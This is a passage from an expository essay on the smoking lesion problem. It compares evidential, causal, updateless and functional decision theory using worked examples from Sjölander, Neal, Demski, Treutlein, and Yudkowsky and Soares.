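Contributors to online decision theory forums have raised this problem many times. Some complain that the usual argument for abstaining relies on two incompatible views of Susan's choice. Getting the score of −37.5 requires treating her act as a random draw from the table, which makes it informative about the lesion. Concluding that she will abstain requires treating it as the output of a rule she always follows. But then she would abstain whether or not she has the lesion, so her act wouldn't be informative.

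A community of EDT followers could notice this too. Among them, smoking isn't correlated with the lesion, so they all start smoking because they enjoy it. The correlation doesn't return, because everyone now smokes, with or without the lesion. They therefore keep their reason to smoke, whereas they would lose their reason to abstain if they all abstained.

Of course, the table doesn't have to describe a population in which everyone follows EDT. Suppose that only 100 of the thousand follow it and abstain, and that the lesion is as common among them as among everyone else:

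| | Lesion, smoke | Lesion, abstain | No lesion, smoke | No lesion, abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow EDT | 0 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Everyone else | 160 | 20 | 160 | 560 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 160 | 640 |

The totals are the same as before. If Susan knows only that she is one of the thousand, her credence in the lesion given that she abstains is 0.059. If she knows that she is one of the 100, her credence is 0.2, because 20 of them have the lesion and all of them abstain. Abstaining then scores −22 instead of −10. She can't calculate a score for smoking from the top row, since nobody in it smokes.

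### Similar bodies and falls from cliffs

The natural reply is that the statistics come from people whose decision rules nobody recorded but whose bodies resemble Susan's, so whatever gives them cancer should give it to her too. If she accepted data only from people who reason exactly as she does, she would have hardly any data on smoking or anything else. Suppose that everyone who has ever fallen off a cliff was drunk and wasn't following EDT. A sober follower of EDT would be mad to conclude that she has no evidence that falling is dangerous.

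Susan needs a reason to keep the statistics on falling but drop the ones on smoking, and critics of EDT doubt that it can supply one. Drunkenness causes falls, which cause deaths, whereas the lesion causes both smoking and cancer. But the fall screens off drunkenness from death just as the lesion screens off smoking from cancer, so the two sets of probabilities could match exactly. A causal diagram would distinguish the two cases, but someone who has only the probabilities can't.

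The cliff example shows that Susan can't dismiss statistics merely because they come from people who reason differently, but it doesn't show that she must accept all of them. How often people with the lesion get cancer depends on their bodies, while how often they smoke depends partly on how they make decisions. An unusual decision rule would therefore give Susan no reason to doubt the 90 per cent cancer rate, but it might give her a good reason to doubt the 80 per cent smoking rate. Similarly, a fall is as dangerous for a sober walker as for a drunk one, but the sober walker needn't expect to fall as often.

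A doctor might reason in the same way about a drug that her colleagues give mainly to their sickest patients. People who take the drug die more often than people who don't. But if she decides without knowing how sick her patient is, her prescribing the drug is no sign that he is very sick, so she shouldn't count the higher death rate among her colleagues' patients against it.

This sorting requires causal knowledge, which an evidential decision theorist can use. But if she always ignores the link between a choice and its causes, she will always agree with CDT, and the dispute between the theories becomes merely verbal. EDT's advice about the lesion differs from CDT's only if, among people who decide as Susan does, those with the lesion still smoke more often.

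### How a follower of EDT might come to smoke

If Susan is certain that she follows EDT and that EDT recommends abstaining, her credence that she will smoke is zero. P(lesion | smoke) is then undefined, so smoking has no evidential value and she can't say that abstaining is better. To give smoking a value, she has to suppose that she might slip and smoke anyway, and that value depends on whether the lesion makes such slips more likely.

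| | Slips unrelated to the lesion | Slips likelier with the lesion |
|---|---|---|
| P(slip), with the lesion | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| P(slip), without the lesion | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| P(lesion, given smoking) | 0.2 | 0.714 |
| P(lesion, given abstaining) | 0.2 | 0.199 |
| Value of smoking | −12 | −55.7 |
| Value of abstaining | −22 | −21.9 |

Slips might be unrelated to the lesion if, for example, Susan occasionally let a die decide to explore her options. Smoking would then be no evidence about the lesion, so EDT would recommend smoking and give each option the same score as CDT does. If the lesion makes slips ten times as likely, EDT recommends abstaining by a wide margin, even though Susan would abstain at least 99 per cent of the time in either case.

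Making the slips rarer doesn't remove the difference. If they were a million times rarer but still ten times as likely with the lesion, smoking would still score −55.7. As long as slips are rare, EDT recommends abstaining if the lesion makes them at least about 1.9 times as likely. So what Susan should do under EDT depends on how much more likely the lesion would make her slips, and nobody has statistics on that. Unless she has reason to think the lesion interferes with her reasoning, the natural assumption is that her slips are unrelated to it, in which case EDT recommends smoking.

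It also matters whether the slip happens while she is deciding or afterward. If the lesion makes her hand reach for a cigarette after she has decided against one, Ahmed's reply to van Fraassen applies: her real choice is whether to *try* to smoke, and trying isn't evidence of the lesion. EDT recommends abstaining only if the lesion interferes with the deciding itself.

### Adding the decision theory to the diagram

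Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, makes the agent's decision theory a variable in the causal model. The model is a set of structural equations. Each equation gives one variable as a function of its direct causes and of an error term, which covers every other influence on it. For the smoking lesion, the variables and their direct causes are:

| Variable | Direct causes in the model |
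|---|---|
| Lesion | none |
| Decision theory | none |
| Subjective model | decision theory |
| Smoking | decision theory, subjective model, lesion |
| Cancer | lesion, smoking |
| Utility | smoking, cancer |

The subjective model contains the agent's beliefs about how the whole system works. An agent, in this framework, is one complete set of values for the error terms, and a population is a distribution over such sets. (Sjölander lets smoking cause cancer in some people, to keep the model general. In Susan's case it never does.)

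If a person follows EDT or CDT, her theory and her subjective model together determine what she does. Once those are fixed, the lesion can't change her choice. Sjölander observes that the lesion can affect smoking only if some people in the population follow neither theory. This is a more exact version of the forum writers' consistency problem, and it explains why all the smokers in the mixed population above had to be in the row for everyone else.

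Sjölander also uses the model to compare how well decision theories perform. He complains that philosophers often claim that one theory outperforms another without saying what good performance is. He imagines a policy-maker who could get a whole population to follow one theory, perhaps through education, and defines the best theory as the one that would give the population the highest average utility. In the running example, 220 people in a thousand would get cancer whichever theory the population followed. If everyone followed CDT, everyone would smoke, and the average utility would be −12. If everyone followed EDT, everyone would abstain, and the average would be −22.

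Sjölander proves his general results from two assumptions. One is that people have accurate subjective models, at least of the quantities that their own theory tells them to use. The other is that a decision theory affects people's utility only through what they do. (This would fail if, for instance, following CDT made people so introspective that they became unhappy.) He then proves three theorems:

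- All followers of EDT choose the same act, and so do all followers of CDT, because both theories, as he defines them, use averages for the whole population.
- CDT does at least as well as any theory that makes everyone choose the same act, and therefore at least as well as EDT.
- A new theory, which he calls *personal decision theory*, does at least as well as any theory whatever.

Under personal decision theory, each agent chooses the act that she expects to have the best result for *her*, rather than the act with the best average result in the population. Suppose that 60 per cent of people would be better off smoking and 40 per cent would be better off abstaining. Under CDT, in Sjölander's sense, everyone smokes, including those who would be better off abstaining. Under personal decision theory, a person smokes only if she expects smoking to be better for her.

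The optimality theorem is less impressive than it sounds, because its assumption about accurate models is so strong here. To have an accurate model of her own case, Susan would have to know exactly what would happen to her if she smoked and if she abstained, including whether she would get cancer. Nobody can do better than a person who knows the outcome of each option and picks the better one, but Susan doesn't know these outcomes.

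The result about CDT and EDT depends on the measure. Sjölander judges a theory by what would happen if someone intervened to impose it on everybody. If the theory affects outcomes only through the act, intervening on the theory is equivalent to intervening on the act, and CDT by definition recommends the act that does best under such an intervention. An evidential decision theorist who rejects that standard for acts has no obvious reason to accept it for theories. Sjölander says the right measure depends on one's perspective, and this one suits a policy-maker well, but Susan isn't choosing a policy for a population.

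The measure can favour EDT over CDT in Newcomb's problem. The predictor might detect which decision theory a player follows, in which case teaching people EDT could change what goes into the boxes. With prizes of £1,000 and £1,000,000, Sjölander's analysis ranks EDT above CDT if imposing EDT would reduce the chance of an empty box by more than 0.1 percentage points. In the smoking lesion problem, teaching people EDT wouldn't change whether they have the lesion. So someone who takes one box but also smokes can point to a relevant difference between the two problems, at least if the predictor responds to the theory and not just to things like age and education.

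Sjölander admits a "touch of circularity" in assuming that followers of EDT have accurate models. Followers of EDT choose by comparing the average utility of smokers with that of abstainers, but who smokes depends partly on what they choose. He answers that the subjective model exists in the agent's mind before she acts and causes her act, and the facts may then match it. This puts the events in a sensible order, but it doesn't solve the consistency problem. If everyone follows EDT and abstains, there are no smokers whose utility could be averaged. If the population is mixed, the averages mostly describe people who follow other rules. A follower of EDT who knew which theory she followed would want to take that into account, but Sjölander's version of EDT leaves it out.

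### A lesion that acts on the decision rule

So far the lesion has had no influence on which theory a person follows. Sjölander's framework allows such an influence, and the idea is older than the smoking lesion problem. In a note to his 1969 paper, Nozick thought that repairing his story of the son who prefers an academic career would require an inherited tendency to *decide* in a certain way. This tendency would show in the genes of a man's parents or in his actual decisions, but not in his preferences. Nozick admitted that he didn't see how to work out the details coherently. He also discussed two brothers in a prisoner's dilemma who may share a gene for choosing the dominant act, so that each brother's choice is evidence about what the other will do.

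Neal examines why Eells and Ahmed dismissed the possibility of a common cause that acts on the decision rule. Eells argued that a rational agent's beliefs and desires settle which act she judges to be correct, and that a common cause might change those beliefs and desires but not the rule she uses. Neal replies that this argument works only if everyone involved has already found the right decision theory and never makes a mistake about it. But many intelligent people have been wrong about Newcomb's problem for decades, whichever side is right.

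Ahmed objects that if the lesion makes people smoke, it should also do so among those who have never heard of it. EDT and CDT give these people the same advice, so a lesion that only affected which theory they followed would make no difference to whether they smoked. The lesion must therefore work in some other way. Neal accepts this for a population in which some people don't know the facts, but he thinks we can still imagine one in which everybody does. He also finds Ahmed's objection odd, since Ahmed himself has argued that a common cause of this kind can undermine the tickle defence in the prisoner's dilemma.

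Neal then describes such a population. Long ago, everyone believed that smoking was correlated with cancer but didn't cause it, although there was no correlation at the time. Everyone also wanted to smoke, though much less than they wanted to avoid cancer. Some smoked and some refrained. Later, researchers found that a real correlation had appeared. A randomized trial showed no difference in cancer rates between people assigned to smoke and people assigned not to, so smoking wasn't the cause. Interviews showed no difference between smokers and non-smokers in their beliefs or desires. All of this is now common knowledge. Neal concludes that some common cause must affect both people's chance of cancer and the decision rule they use, consciously or unconsciously. He concedes that the story is rather implausible, but doesn't think it's much more implausible than the usual one.

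This story avoids the consistency problem, because people in the population follow different rules. Suppose that 80 per cent of people with the lesion follow CDT and smoke, as do 20 per cent of people without it, and that everyone else follows EDT and abstains. These are the figures in the original table. One can now compare the two theories in two ways:

| Average utility | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
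| Among the people who follow the theory now | −37.5 | −10 |
| If everyone followed the theory | −12 | −22 |

Sjölander's measure gives the bottom row, and his second theorem still applies, since the lesion's effect on people's theories doesn't violate his assumptions. An evidential decision theorist can point to the top row instead. These are the same numbers that EDT and CDT originally gave for abstaining and smoking, so comparing whole theories hasn't brought the two sides closer to agreement.

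### Neal's argument for smoking anyway

Neal thinks Susan should smoke even in this population. He imagines finding that good decision-makers get cancer more often than bad ones, perhaps because a gene affects both thinking and cancer, or because early-stage cancer makes people more rational. Nobody would try to avoid cancer by acting irrationally, and Neal wonders whether the idea is even coherent. Susan's first impulse is to smoke, because she enjoys it, and he thinks the correlation gives her no more reason to change her mind here than in the ordinary case.

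Neal also considers two familiar taunts. A non-smoker might ask a smoker with cancer, "If you're so smart, why are ya dying?" The smoker can answer that she has the lesion through no fault of her own, as she could in the version where the lesion affected her desires. But Neal is less sure that she can tell the non-smoker that he could have done better. In her view, a non-smoker without the lesion lacks the clear-headedness it brings, and could have chosen well only by an unusual effort.

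An evidential decision theorist can resist the comparison with good and bad decision-makers because it works only if smoking is rational, which is what the two sides disagree about. If abstaining is rational, the people who get cancer more often are the ones who decide *badly*, and Susan can abstain without doing anything she considers irrational.

Neal also challenges anyone who would abstain here but smoke when the lesion acts on desire. He asks how such a person would explain away the intuition in favour of smoking in the ordinary case. She can point out that the tickle defence is available only when the lesion acts on desire. When it acts on her decision rule, there is no desire for her to notice, so her choice is the first sign she gets. This reply won't satisfy someone who thinks Susan should smoke simply because smoking can't give her the lesion, but that person already accepts CDT.

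She might also try to show that EDT recommends smoking after all, a possibility that Neal mentions but doesn't pursue. Suppose Susan *knows* that she follows EDT. Of the 680 people who follow it, 40 have the lesion, so her credence that she has it is 0.059 before she does anything. If her slips have nothing to do with the lesion, smoking wouldn't raise this figure. Smoking would then score 0 and abstaining −10, and EDT would recommend smoking. But this brings back the consistency problem, because the followers of EDT who know they follow it would all smoke and so couldn't be the abstainers in Neal's story.

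For EDT to recommend abstaining, Susan must be unsure which rule she follows. She could easily be unsure, since most people have never heard of EDT or CDT, and those who have may not reason as they think they do. Her act is then evidence about her rule, and therefore about the lesion. If she has no better information about herself, the scores are again −37.5 and −10.

### Paying to find out

Neal raises a further objection to EDT by supposing that Susan can pay a small sum to find out whether she has the lesion, though the knowledge has no value for her in itself. A follower of CDT would refuse the test, since she will smoke whatever the result. Neal thinks EDT would recommend paying for the test and then smoking whatever the result, which seems to him clearly irrational.

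In the running example, whether Susan should buy the test depends on what buying it would reveal about her. If buying it reveals nothing about whether she has the lesion, her credence stays at 0.2, and the plan of taking the test and then smoking scores −12 before the fee. Abstaining scores −10, so under EDT she should abstain without buying the test. But a follower of CDT wouldn't buy the test, so buying it may be a sign that she follows EDT and is therefore less likely to have the lesion. If buying it is as strong a sign of not having the lesion as abstaining is, her credence falls to 0.059 and the plan scores 0 before the fee. She should then be willing to pay almost 10, the full value of smoking to her.

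Ahmed replies to a similar argument about Newcomb's problem, which Neal takes from the philosopher John Pollock. In Pollock's story, a gene determines both what the player tends to choose and what the predictor forecasts, and the player can take a genetic test for $500. Ahmed points out that the player faces a different problem once she has the result, because her act is no longer evidence about what is in the box. So it can be rational to take one box without the test and both boxes after it, whatever the result. He says that assuming otherwise begs the question against EDT.

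He is right that this isn't inconsistent, and Susan isn't inconsistent either. This is still awkward for EDT. Susan would give up nearly all the value of smoking for information that will lead her to smoke whatever it turns out to be, when she could have smoked without giving up anything. A committed evidential decision theorist can accept that, but someone undecided between the theories would have a fair reason to side with Neal.

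## Rebuilding the case with agents who cannot see their own preferences

An agent might be unsure what she wants, rather than which rule she follows. In *Smoking Lesion Steelman* (2017), Abram Demski rebuilds the problem around this kind of ignorance. He considers the original problem ill-posed because of the consistency problem, in which followers of EDT would all abstain, with or without the lesion. In his version, the agents differ in what they want, so they can all follow the same theory and still act differently.

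As in the tickle defence, EDT and CDT agree when an agent can take account of everything that influences its decision, but imperfect agents often can't. Demski was also testing the idea that EDT goes wrong in these cases, and that CDT's purpose is to correct the error by cutting the links that fuller knowledge would have screened off.

### Robots that act on hidden preferences

Demski's agents are robots with two parts. The *epistemic module* holds a robot's beliefs, including its beliefs about causes if it follows CDT. The *decision module* takes probabilities from the epistemic module, combines them with the robot's utility function, and picks the act with the highest score.

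The epistemic module has no access to the utility function or the scores, and the robots can't read their own source code or introspect. A robot therefore acts on its preferences without an accurate belief about what they are, and it can only infer them from what it does. This blocks the tickle defence, because the robot has no desire it could notice before it acts.

Half the robots are smoke-lovers, who value smoking at +10. The others value it at −1, because tobacco costs something. All of them value being destroyed at −100. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys every smoke-lover, whether or not it smokes. The robots know all this but have never seen the list.

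| | Destroyed | Not destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover smokes | −90 | +10 |
| Smoke-lover abstains | −100 | 0 |
| Non-smoke-lover smokes | −101 | −1 |
| Non-smoke-lover abstains | −100 | 0 |

A smoke-lover's decision module uses the top two rows. It gives weight to the right-hand column because the robot believes it may not be a smoke-lover.

Smoking has no effect on a robot's type, so under CDT the chance of destruction is 0.5 for both acts. A smoke-lover scores smoking at 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × 10 = −40 and abstaining at −50, so it smokes. A non-smoke-lover scores smoking at −51 and abstaining at −50, so it abstains.

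### Why EDT needs occasional random acts

EDT can't assign an expected utility to smoking if no robot ever smokes, just as it couldn't for Susan unless she might slip. Demski therefore assumes *exploration*, meaning that every robot occasionally acts at random, so even a robot with no reason to smoke does so with a tiny probability ε. This gives the robots a record of both acts and barely lowers their expected utility.

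What the record shows depends on how often each type smokes. Non-smoke-lovers smoke only when exploring. For smoke-lovers there are several possibilities to try, with ε close to zero:

| How often smoke-lovers smoke | P(smoke-lover, given smoking) | P(smoke-lover, given abstaining) | Value of smoking | Value of abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only when exploring (ε) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −40 | −50 |
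| Half as often again (1.5ε) | 0.6 | 0.5 | −50 | −50 |
| Always, except when exploring | about 1 | about 0 | about −90 | about 0 |

If smoke-lovers smoke only when exploring, smoking isn't evidence of anything, so they start to smoke. But if they all smoke, smoking becomes a near-certain sign of destruction, so they stop. The balance is at 1.5ε, where a smoke-lover calculates the same value for smoking and not smoking. Demski suggests that a little noise in the robots' calculations could keep them at that balance.

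So EDT smoke-lovers almost never smoke, although smoking would be worth 10 to each and wouldn't affect the hunter. With ε near zero, a population of EDT robots averages about −50 and a population of CDT robots about −45. Demski doesn't think choosing a policy in advance would help either, because there is no position of greater ignorance from which it would be useful to choose.

One commenter on *Smoking Lesion Steelman* worked out the equilibrium for any share *n* of smoke-lovers. If *n* is below 0.9, smoke-lovers smoke with probability ε × (1 + 1/(9*n* − 10*n*²)), which is 1.5ε when *n* is 0.5. If *n* is above 0.9, they smoke with probability 10 − 9/*n*, so when 95 per cent of agents are smoke-lovers, a little over half of those smoke-lovers smoke. A short Python simulation matched both formulas.

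The threshold is 90 per cent because deliberate smoking would make a robot almost certain that it was a smoke-lover, and would score −90. Abstaining would look equally bad only if it left the robot 90 per cent sure that it was a smoke-lover. That can't happen when fewer than 90 per cent of robots are smoke-lovers, because any smoke-lovers who smoke reduce the share of smoke-lovers among the abstainers.

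These conditional values can also be defined without exploration. *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* takes limits of policies that give every act some probability, so an agent never has to perform the inferior act at random. But as with Susan's slips, the limit can depend on how the probabilities shrink. A smoke-lover's choice depends on the ratio between the two types' rates of smoking, however small those rates are.

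### The same ignorance turned against CDT

Johannes Treutlein replied in the comments that robots like these can make CDT fail as well. In his version, the robots don't care whether the hunter destroys them. Smoking gives a smoke-lover 10 units of pleasure, but afterwards it gets sick and loses 100, unless the hunter destroys it first. Non-smoke-lovers never have a reason to smoke.

| | Destroyed | Not destroyed |
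|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover smokes | 10 | −90 |
| Smoke-lover abstains | 0 | 0 |
| Non-smoke-lover smokes | −100 | −100 |
| Non-smoke-lover abstains | 0 | 0 |

The hunter still destroys all the smoke-lovers, so a smoke-lover that smokes will get 10. But a CDT smoke-lover thinks it has only a 0.5 chance of being one. It scores smoking at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40 and abstains, as it would at any credence below 0.9. An EDT smoke-lover reasons that only smoke-lovers would choose to smoke, so if it smokes, it is almost certainly a smoke-lover. It therefore scores smoking at about 10 and smokes.

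EDT's success is less secure than Treutlein's calculation suggests. If smoke-lovers smoke only when exploring, half of the robots that smoke are non-smoke-lovers, and EDT also gives smoking a value of −40. With equal numbers of each type, EDT favors smoking only if smoke-lovers smoke more than nine times as often as the others. So EDT robots could settle into either smoking or abstaining, depending on how they started, whereas CDT robots always abstain.

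Another commenter defended CDT's advice with a story about a magic sword. The sword guides good people to heroic deeds, worth 10 to them, and makes evil people itch for life, worth −100. People in this kingdom don't know whether they are good or evil. A good person's payoffs match a smoke-lover's in Treutlein's table. If most people are evil and a good person can't introspect, she should surely leave the sword alone. A real person might notice a warm feeling at the thought of wielding it and infer that she is good, but the robots have no such feelings.

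Treutlein traced both problems to an inconsistency in the robots' calculations. A smoke-lover gives some credence to being a non-smoke-lover, but scores that possibility with a *smoke-lover's* utilities. A consistent robot would use each type's utilities for the case where it belongs to that type. In Demski's version, the expected utility of smoking would then be 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × (−1) = −45.5, and that of abstaining would be −50. Both types would make the same calculation and smoke, so smoking would not be evidence of a robot's type, and EDT and CDT would agree. In Treutlein's version, both types would abstain under either theory.

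### A bad theory or a bad design?

Demski admits that his robot is "simply a bad agent design" but defends the example as a plausible extrapolation of AI systems at the time and a fair model of how people can be ignorant of their own values. He would have preferred an example without the design flaw but didn't have one.

A third commenter tried to supply one. An agent may attempt a mission worth 100 if it succeeds and −1,000 if it fails, with even odds. It can first give up 10 to run a computation that will move the chance of success to 1 or 99 per cent. Under CDT, computing first has an expected value of 34.5, and attempting the mission blind has an expected value of −450. The commenter argued that EDT agents couldn't settle into always running the computation. If they did, an agent could take its own attempt as evidence that it had computed and got the 99 per cent result, and so attempt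 the mission without computing. The commenter expected EDT agents usually to compute but sometimes to attempt the mission blind.

Demski replied that EDT uses everything the agent knows, including the fact that it hasn't run the computation. The few times the agent acted without running it while exploring would have turned out badly, and the agent would learn from them. The commenter mostly conceded, but kept the example to illustrate how badly an agent has to be designed before EDT and CDT recommend different actions.

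The robot case counts mostly against the robots' design. A robot's decision module contains its preferences but its beliefs don't, so it can lose 10 under either theory. The comparison still favours CDT in one respect. An EDT smoke-lover gives up 10 that it would have gained whichever type it was, while a CDT smoke-lover in Treutlein's version turns down a gamble that is bad given the probabilities it assigns. This won't persuade a committed evidential decision theorist, who already rejects that kind of dominance reasoning in Susan's case.

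*How to not do decision theory backwards* (2026) objects to arguments that start from a verdict about what to do and use it to justify a claim about how to decide. Both robot stories make it easy to argue this way, since a small change in the payoffs is enough to change which theory looks foolish. Treutlein's explanation of why the calculations go wrong is more useful than either verdict.

### Using the evidence without mistaking it for influence

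Treutlein's example helped bring Demski close to giving up on CDT, but later in 2017 he returned to something like it. He imagined a football fan who always forgets which team is his favourite but, on impulse, nearly always buys the right team's mug. Under EDT he should buy a mug, since whichever one he picks is probably right. Under CDT he ignores that connection, and since each mug considered on its own is more likely to be wrong than right, he buys nothing. Demski concluded that EDT confuses evidence with influence, while CDT discards the evidence along with the supposed influence.

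He proposed a rule that combines the two theories. The agent supposes that it has chosen an act, updates its beliefs on that supposition, and then asks, as CDT would, whether switching to another act would do better. It may choose only an act that passes. (Demski later recognised this as ratifiability, a condition that Jeffrey had already proposed.)

In the original robot case, a smoke-lover that supposes it will smoke expects destruction. It scores smoking at −90 and abstaining at −100, so it sticks with smoking. If it supposes it will abstain, it is less sure of destruction, but smoking still scores 10 higher, so it switches, and only smoking passes. In Treutlein's version, both acts pass, because a smoke-lover that expects to smoke still prefers to smoke, while one that expects to abstain thinks smoking is too risky.

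The rule therefore needs a way to choose between acts that pass, and picking the one with the higher expected value can give the wrong answer. Suppose smoke-lovers in Treutlein's version also hate being smoke-lovers, which lowers their utility by 1,000. Smoking then has an expected value of about −990, because it reveals the robot's type, and abstaining about −500, because it leaves the type uncertain. The comparison favors abstaining, even though the robot is a smoke-lover either way. Demski found no satisfactory general solution to this problem.

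### When EDT and CDT agree

Demski then worked out conditions under which the two theories always allow the same choices. He assumed that the agent decides on a probability for each act and that a random process picks the act accordingly. The result needs three assumptions:

- Every act has at least some small probability, so that EDT's conditional values exist.
- The agent knows, when it evaluates its acts, which probabilities it has settled on.
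- Nothing but this decision influences the act. Whatever else might correlate with the act does so only through the decision or as a result of the act.

Given these assumptions, the proof is short. The known decision screens off the act from everything that influenced the decision, so performing the act gives no further evidence about those influences. Removing the arrows into the act, as CDT does, therefore changes nothing. Demski also sketched a version for agents with only approximate self-knowledge, in which the EDT and CDT scores get closer as the self-knowledge improves.

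A smoke-loving robot that met these conditions would smoke. Suppose it has settled on smoking except when exploring. Non-smoke-lovers never settle on that, so it can infer before acting that it is a smoke-lover. It then expects destruction even if exploration makes it abstain, so smoking scores −90 and abstaining −100 under both theories. This is a strong form of the tickle defence, in which the robot learns its preference from its decision rather than from a felt desire.

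This is consistent with Susan's case, where EDT's scores stayed at −37.5 and −10 as she grew more confident that she would smoke. Her confidence was a guess about a choice that the lesion could still influence, while Demski's agent knows that all its remaining uncertainty comes from a random process unrelated to its type. The conditions also remove the robots' ignorance rather than show that EDT can cope with it, so they support the view that the original failure came from the design.

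### When something can predict the random acts

The third assumption fails if a predictor can foresee the agent's random acts as well as its decision. Demski's version of Newcomb's problem shows the difference this makes. The player receives 10 times the probability that the predictor assigned to her taking one box, and loses 1 if she takes one box.

| | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor shares the agent's own probability *p* of one-boxing | 10*p* − 1 | 10*p* |
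| Predictor foresees the act itself | 9 | 0 |

In the top row, the prediction depends only on what the agent already knows about itself, so taking two boxes scores 1 higher whatever *p* is. Demski proved that one kind of EDT agent, which uses a logical inductor, learns to take two boxes here. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims, including claims about the agent's own behaviour, and improves them over time. In the bottom row, the forecast is correct even when the agent takes one box at random, so EDT recommends one box. CDT treats the forecast as already fixed and still recommends two.

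The same question arises for the woman Death is pursuing in Damascus. *Dicing with death* considers what happens if she is still undecided after deliberating and some other mechanism has to break the tie. If Death can't predict that mechanism or a coin toss, CDT requires her to stay undecided, which gives her an even chance of survival. If Death can predict everything, she dies wherever she goes. Demski points out that CDT would still have her flee half the time, as if randomising could help, whereas EDT would not.

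To make the theories agree even here, Demski proposed the Law of Logical Causality. It says that an agent must treat an event as an *effect* of its act if learning of the event would change the probability the agent gives to that act. A perfect forecast would then count as an effect of the player's choice, and CDT would recommend taking one box too.

This is a proposal, not a theorem, and it has an odd consequence for the smoking lesion. Suppose the lesion works like a trembling hand, making people smoke after they have decided. Even for someone who knew her decision, the lesion would still be correlated with smoking, and Demski suggests that it might then count as an effect of smoking. CDT could agree with EDT that she should abstain, but only by treating a lesion she may have had for years as caused by her smoking, which few causal decision theorists would want to do.

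### How much of this Demski has proved

The equivalence result and the logical inductor result both follow from their assumptions. Demski proved that EDT and CDT agents built on logical inductors can settle into the same behaviour only in a case he called fairly boring, where the payoff depends only on the act. He conjectured that they can also do so across a broader class of problems.

The third assumption has also rested on informal arguments. In *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)*, Demski (posting as abramdemski, 2018) defends it by asking how an agent could learn what its acts would lead to. He proposes that an agent shouldn't hold expectations that experience could systematically correct. His example is a game of matching pennies against an opponent who sees the agent's move first. The agent always gets 0, but its other move would have won 1 if the opponent's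 reply had stayed the same. A CDT agent that believes this, and can't predict its own move, comes to expect 0.5 from each move. It would therefore keep playing rather than accept a sure 0.25, while an agent that expected 0 would accept.

Demski says that none of these arguments is conclusive, and they cover only acts that the agent keeps performing as it learns. An agent that never smokes gets no experience that could correct its belief about what would happen if it smoked. An argument in *Dutch-Booking CDT* has a similar limit. A Dutch book is a set of bets that together guarantee a loss, and a bookmaker can construct one against a CDT agent whose causal expectations differ from its evidential ones. But the loss is proportional to the probability of the act, so it is close to zero for an act the agent almost never performs.

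## Calculating what updateless and functional decision theory recommend

Under updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent chooses a *policy*, which is a rule that assigns an act to each possible observation. She picks the policy that is best by the probabilities she held before observing anything, whereas Susan and the robots have so far evaluated acts using what they believe at the moment of choice. The theory goes back to Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), in which Dai asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI. The algorithm can access its own source code and a string of data representing all its memories and sensory input, and it must choose an output.

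### The updateless formula

Write π for a policy and K, as before, for a state of the world. The updateless value of a policy is

W(π) = Σ P(K | my program computes π) × u(K and π)

Here P stands for the agent's prior probabilities, before any observation. The formula uses conditional probabilities, as EDT's does, but a UDT agent conditions on which policy her program computes rather than on her act.

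In the basic case Susan observes nothing relevant, so she has only two policies to compare. Suppose that she would run the same program with or without the lesion. Learning that this program computes "smoke" would then tell her nothing about whether she has the lesion, and its probability stays at 0.2 under both policies:

- W(smoke) = 0.2 × (−80) + 0.8 × 5 = −12
- W(abstain) = 0.2 × (−90) + 0.8 × (−5) = −22

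CDT gives the same scores, but only by ignoring the correlation between smoking and the lesion. An updateless agent's calculation contains no such correlation. The smokers in the original table have the lesion more often because people differ in their desires or in how they decide, whereas Susan is considering the output of a single program.

Policies matter more once she has something to observe. Suppose she can tell whether she has the desire from the earlier example, which 27.5 per cent of people have. She now has four policies:

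| Policy | Probability of smoking | Updateless value |
|---|---|---|
| Always smoke | 1 | −12 |
| Smoke only without the desire | 0.725 | −14.75 |
| Smoke only with the desire | 0.275 | −19.25 |
| Never smoke | 0 | −22 |

Her chance of cancer is 0.22 under every policy, so the policies differ only in how often she enjoys a cigarette. She should therefore smoke regardless of what she observes.

This assumes her program responds only to what she can observe. If a hidden desire could change the program's output, she would in effect run one program if she had the desire and a different one if she didn't, and she wouldn't know which one she was running.

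### Two procedures, one of them in control

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) analyses a case of this kind. In functional decision theory (FDT), an agent chooses an output for her decision procedure. FDT is a close relative of UDT, and Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that also evaluates policies. But they represent the procedure's output as a variable on a causal diagram and intervene on it, as a causal decision theorist intervenes on the act. They don't condition on the output because nobody has defined conditional probabilities for false mathematical claims.

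In this version of the smoking lesion, the lesion causes fatal cancer 99 per cent of the time, and people without it get cancer 1 per cent of the time. The lesion also makes people love smoking, so smoking is worth $1,000 to people who have it and −$1 to people who don't. Not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. The dollar amounts stand for utility.

An agent's utility function helps determine her output, so an FDT agent called Fiona could be running either of two procedures, one that uses the smoke-lover's utilities and one that doesn't. In the diagram, the lesion determines which procedure controls her act, and no arrow leads from either procedure to cancer. If Fiona could inspect her own preferences, she would know whether she had the lesion, and the problem rules out her knowing this. She therefore has to calculate with a utility function she can't identify.

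Suppose she does have the lesion. Let *p* be her credence that she has it, and *q* her credence that the other procedure, the one she would run without it, outputs "smoke". She imagines her actual procedure giving each output in turn:

- Smoke: *p* × $11,000 + (1 − *p*) × ($990,000 + *q* × $1,000)
- Abstain: *p* × $10,000 + (1 − *p*) × ($990,000 + *q* × $1,000)

Changing the output does not change *p*, so smoking is better by *p* × $1,000, and she smokes. In the second half of each line, smoking is valued at $1,000 even for someone without the lesion, who would dislike it. Treutlein found the same mismatch in the robot case, where it changed the recommendation. Here it does not, because the mistaken term is the same in both lines.

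If only people with the lesion enjoy cigarettes, the running example's numbers give smoking a score of −20 and abstaining a score of −22. The margin is 2 instead of 10 because the smoke-lover's procedure controls the act in only one case out of five. The correlation would persist in a population of such agents, because everyone with the lesion would smoke and everyone else would abstain. Fiona could therefore infer from her decision that she has the lesion, but this wouldn't give her a reason to change it.

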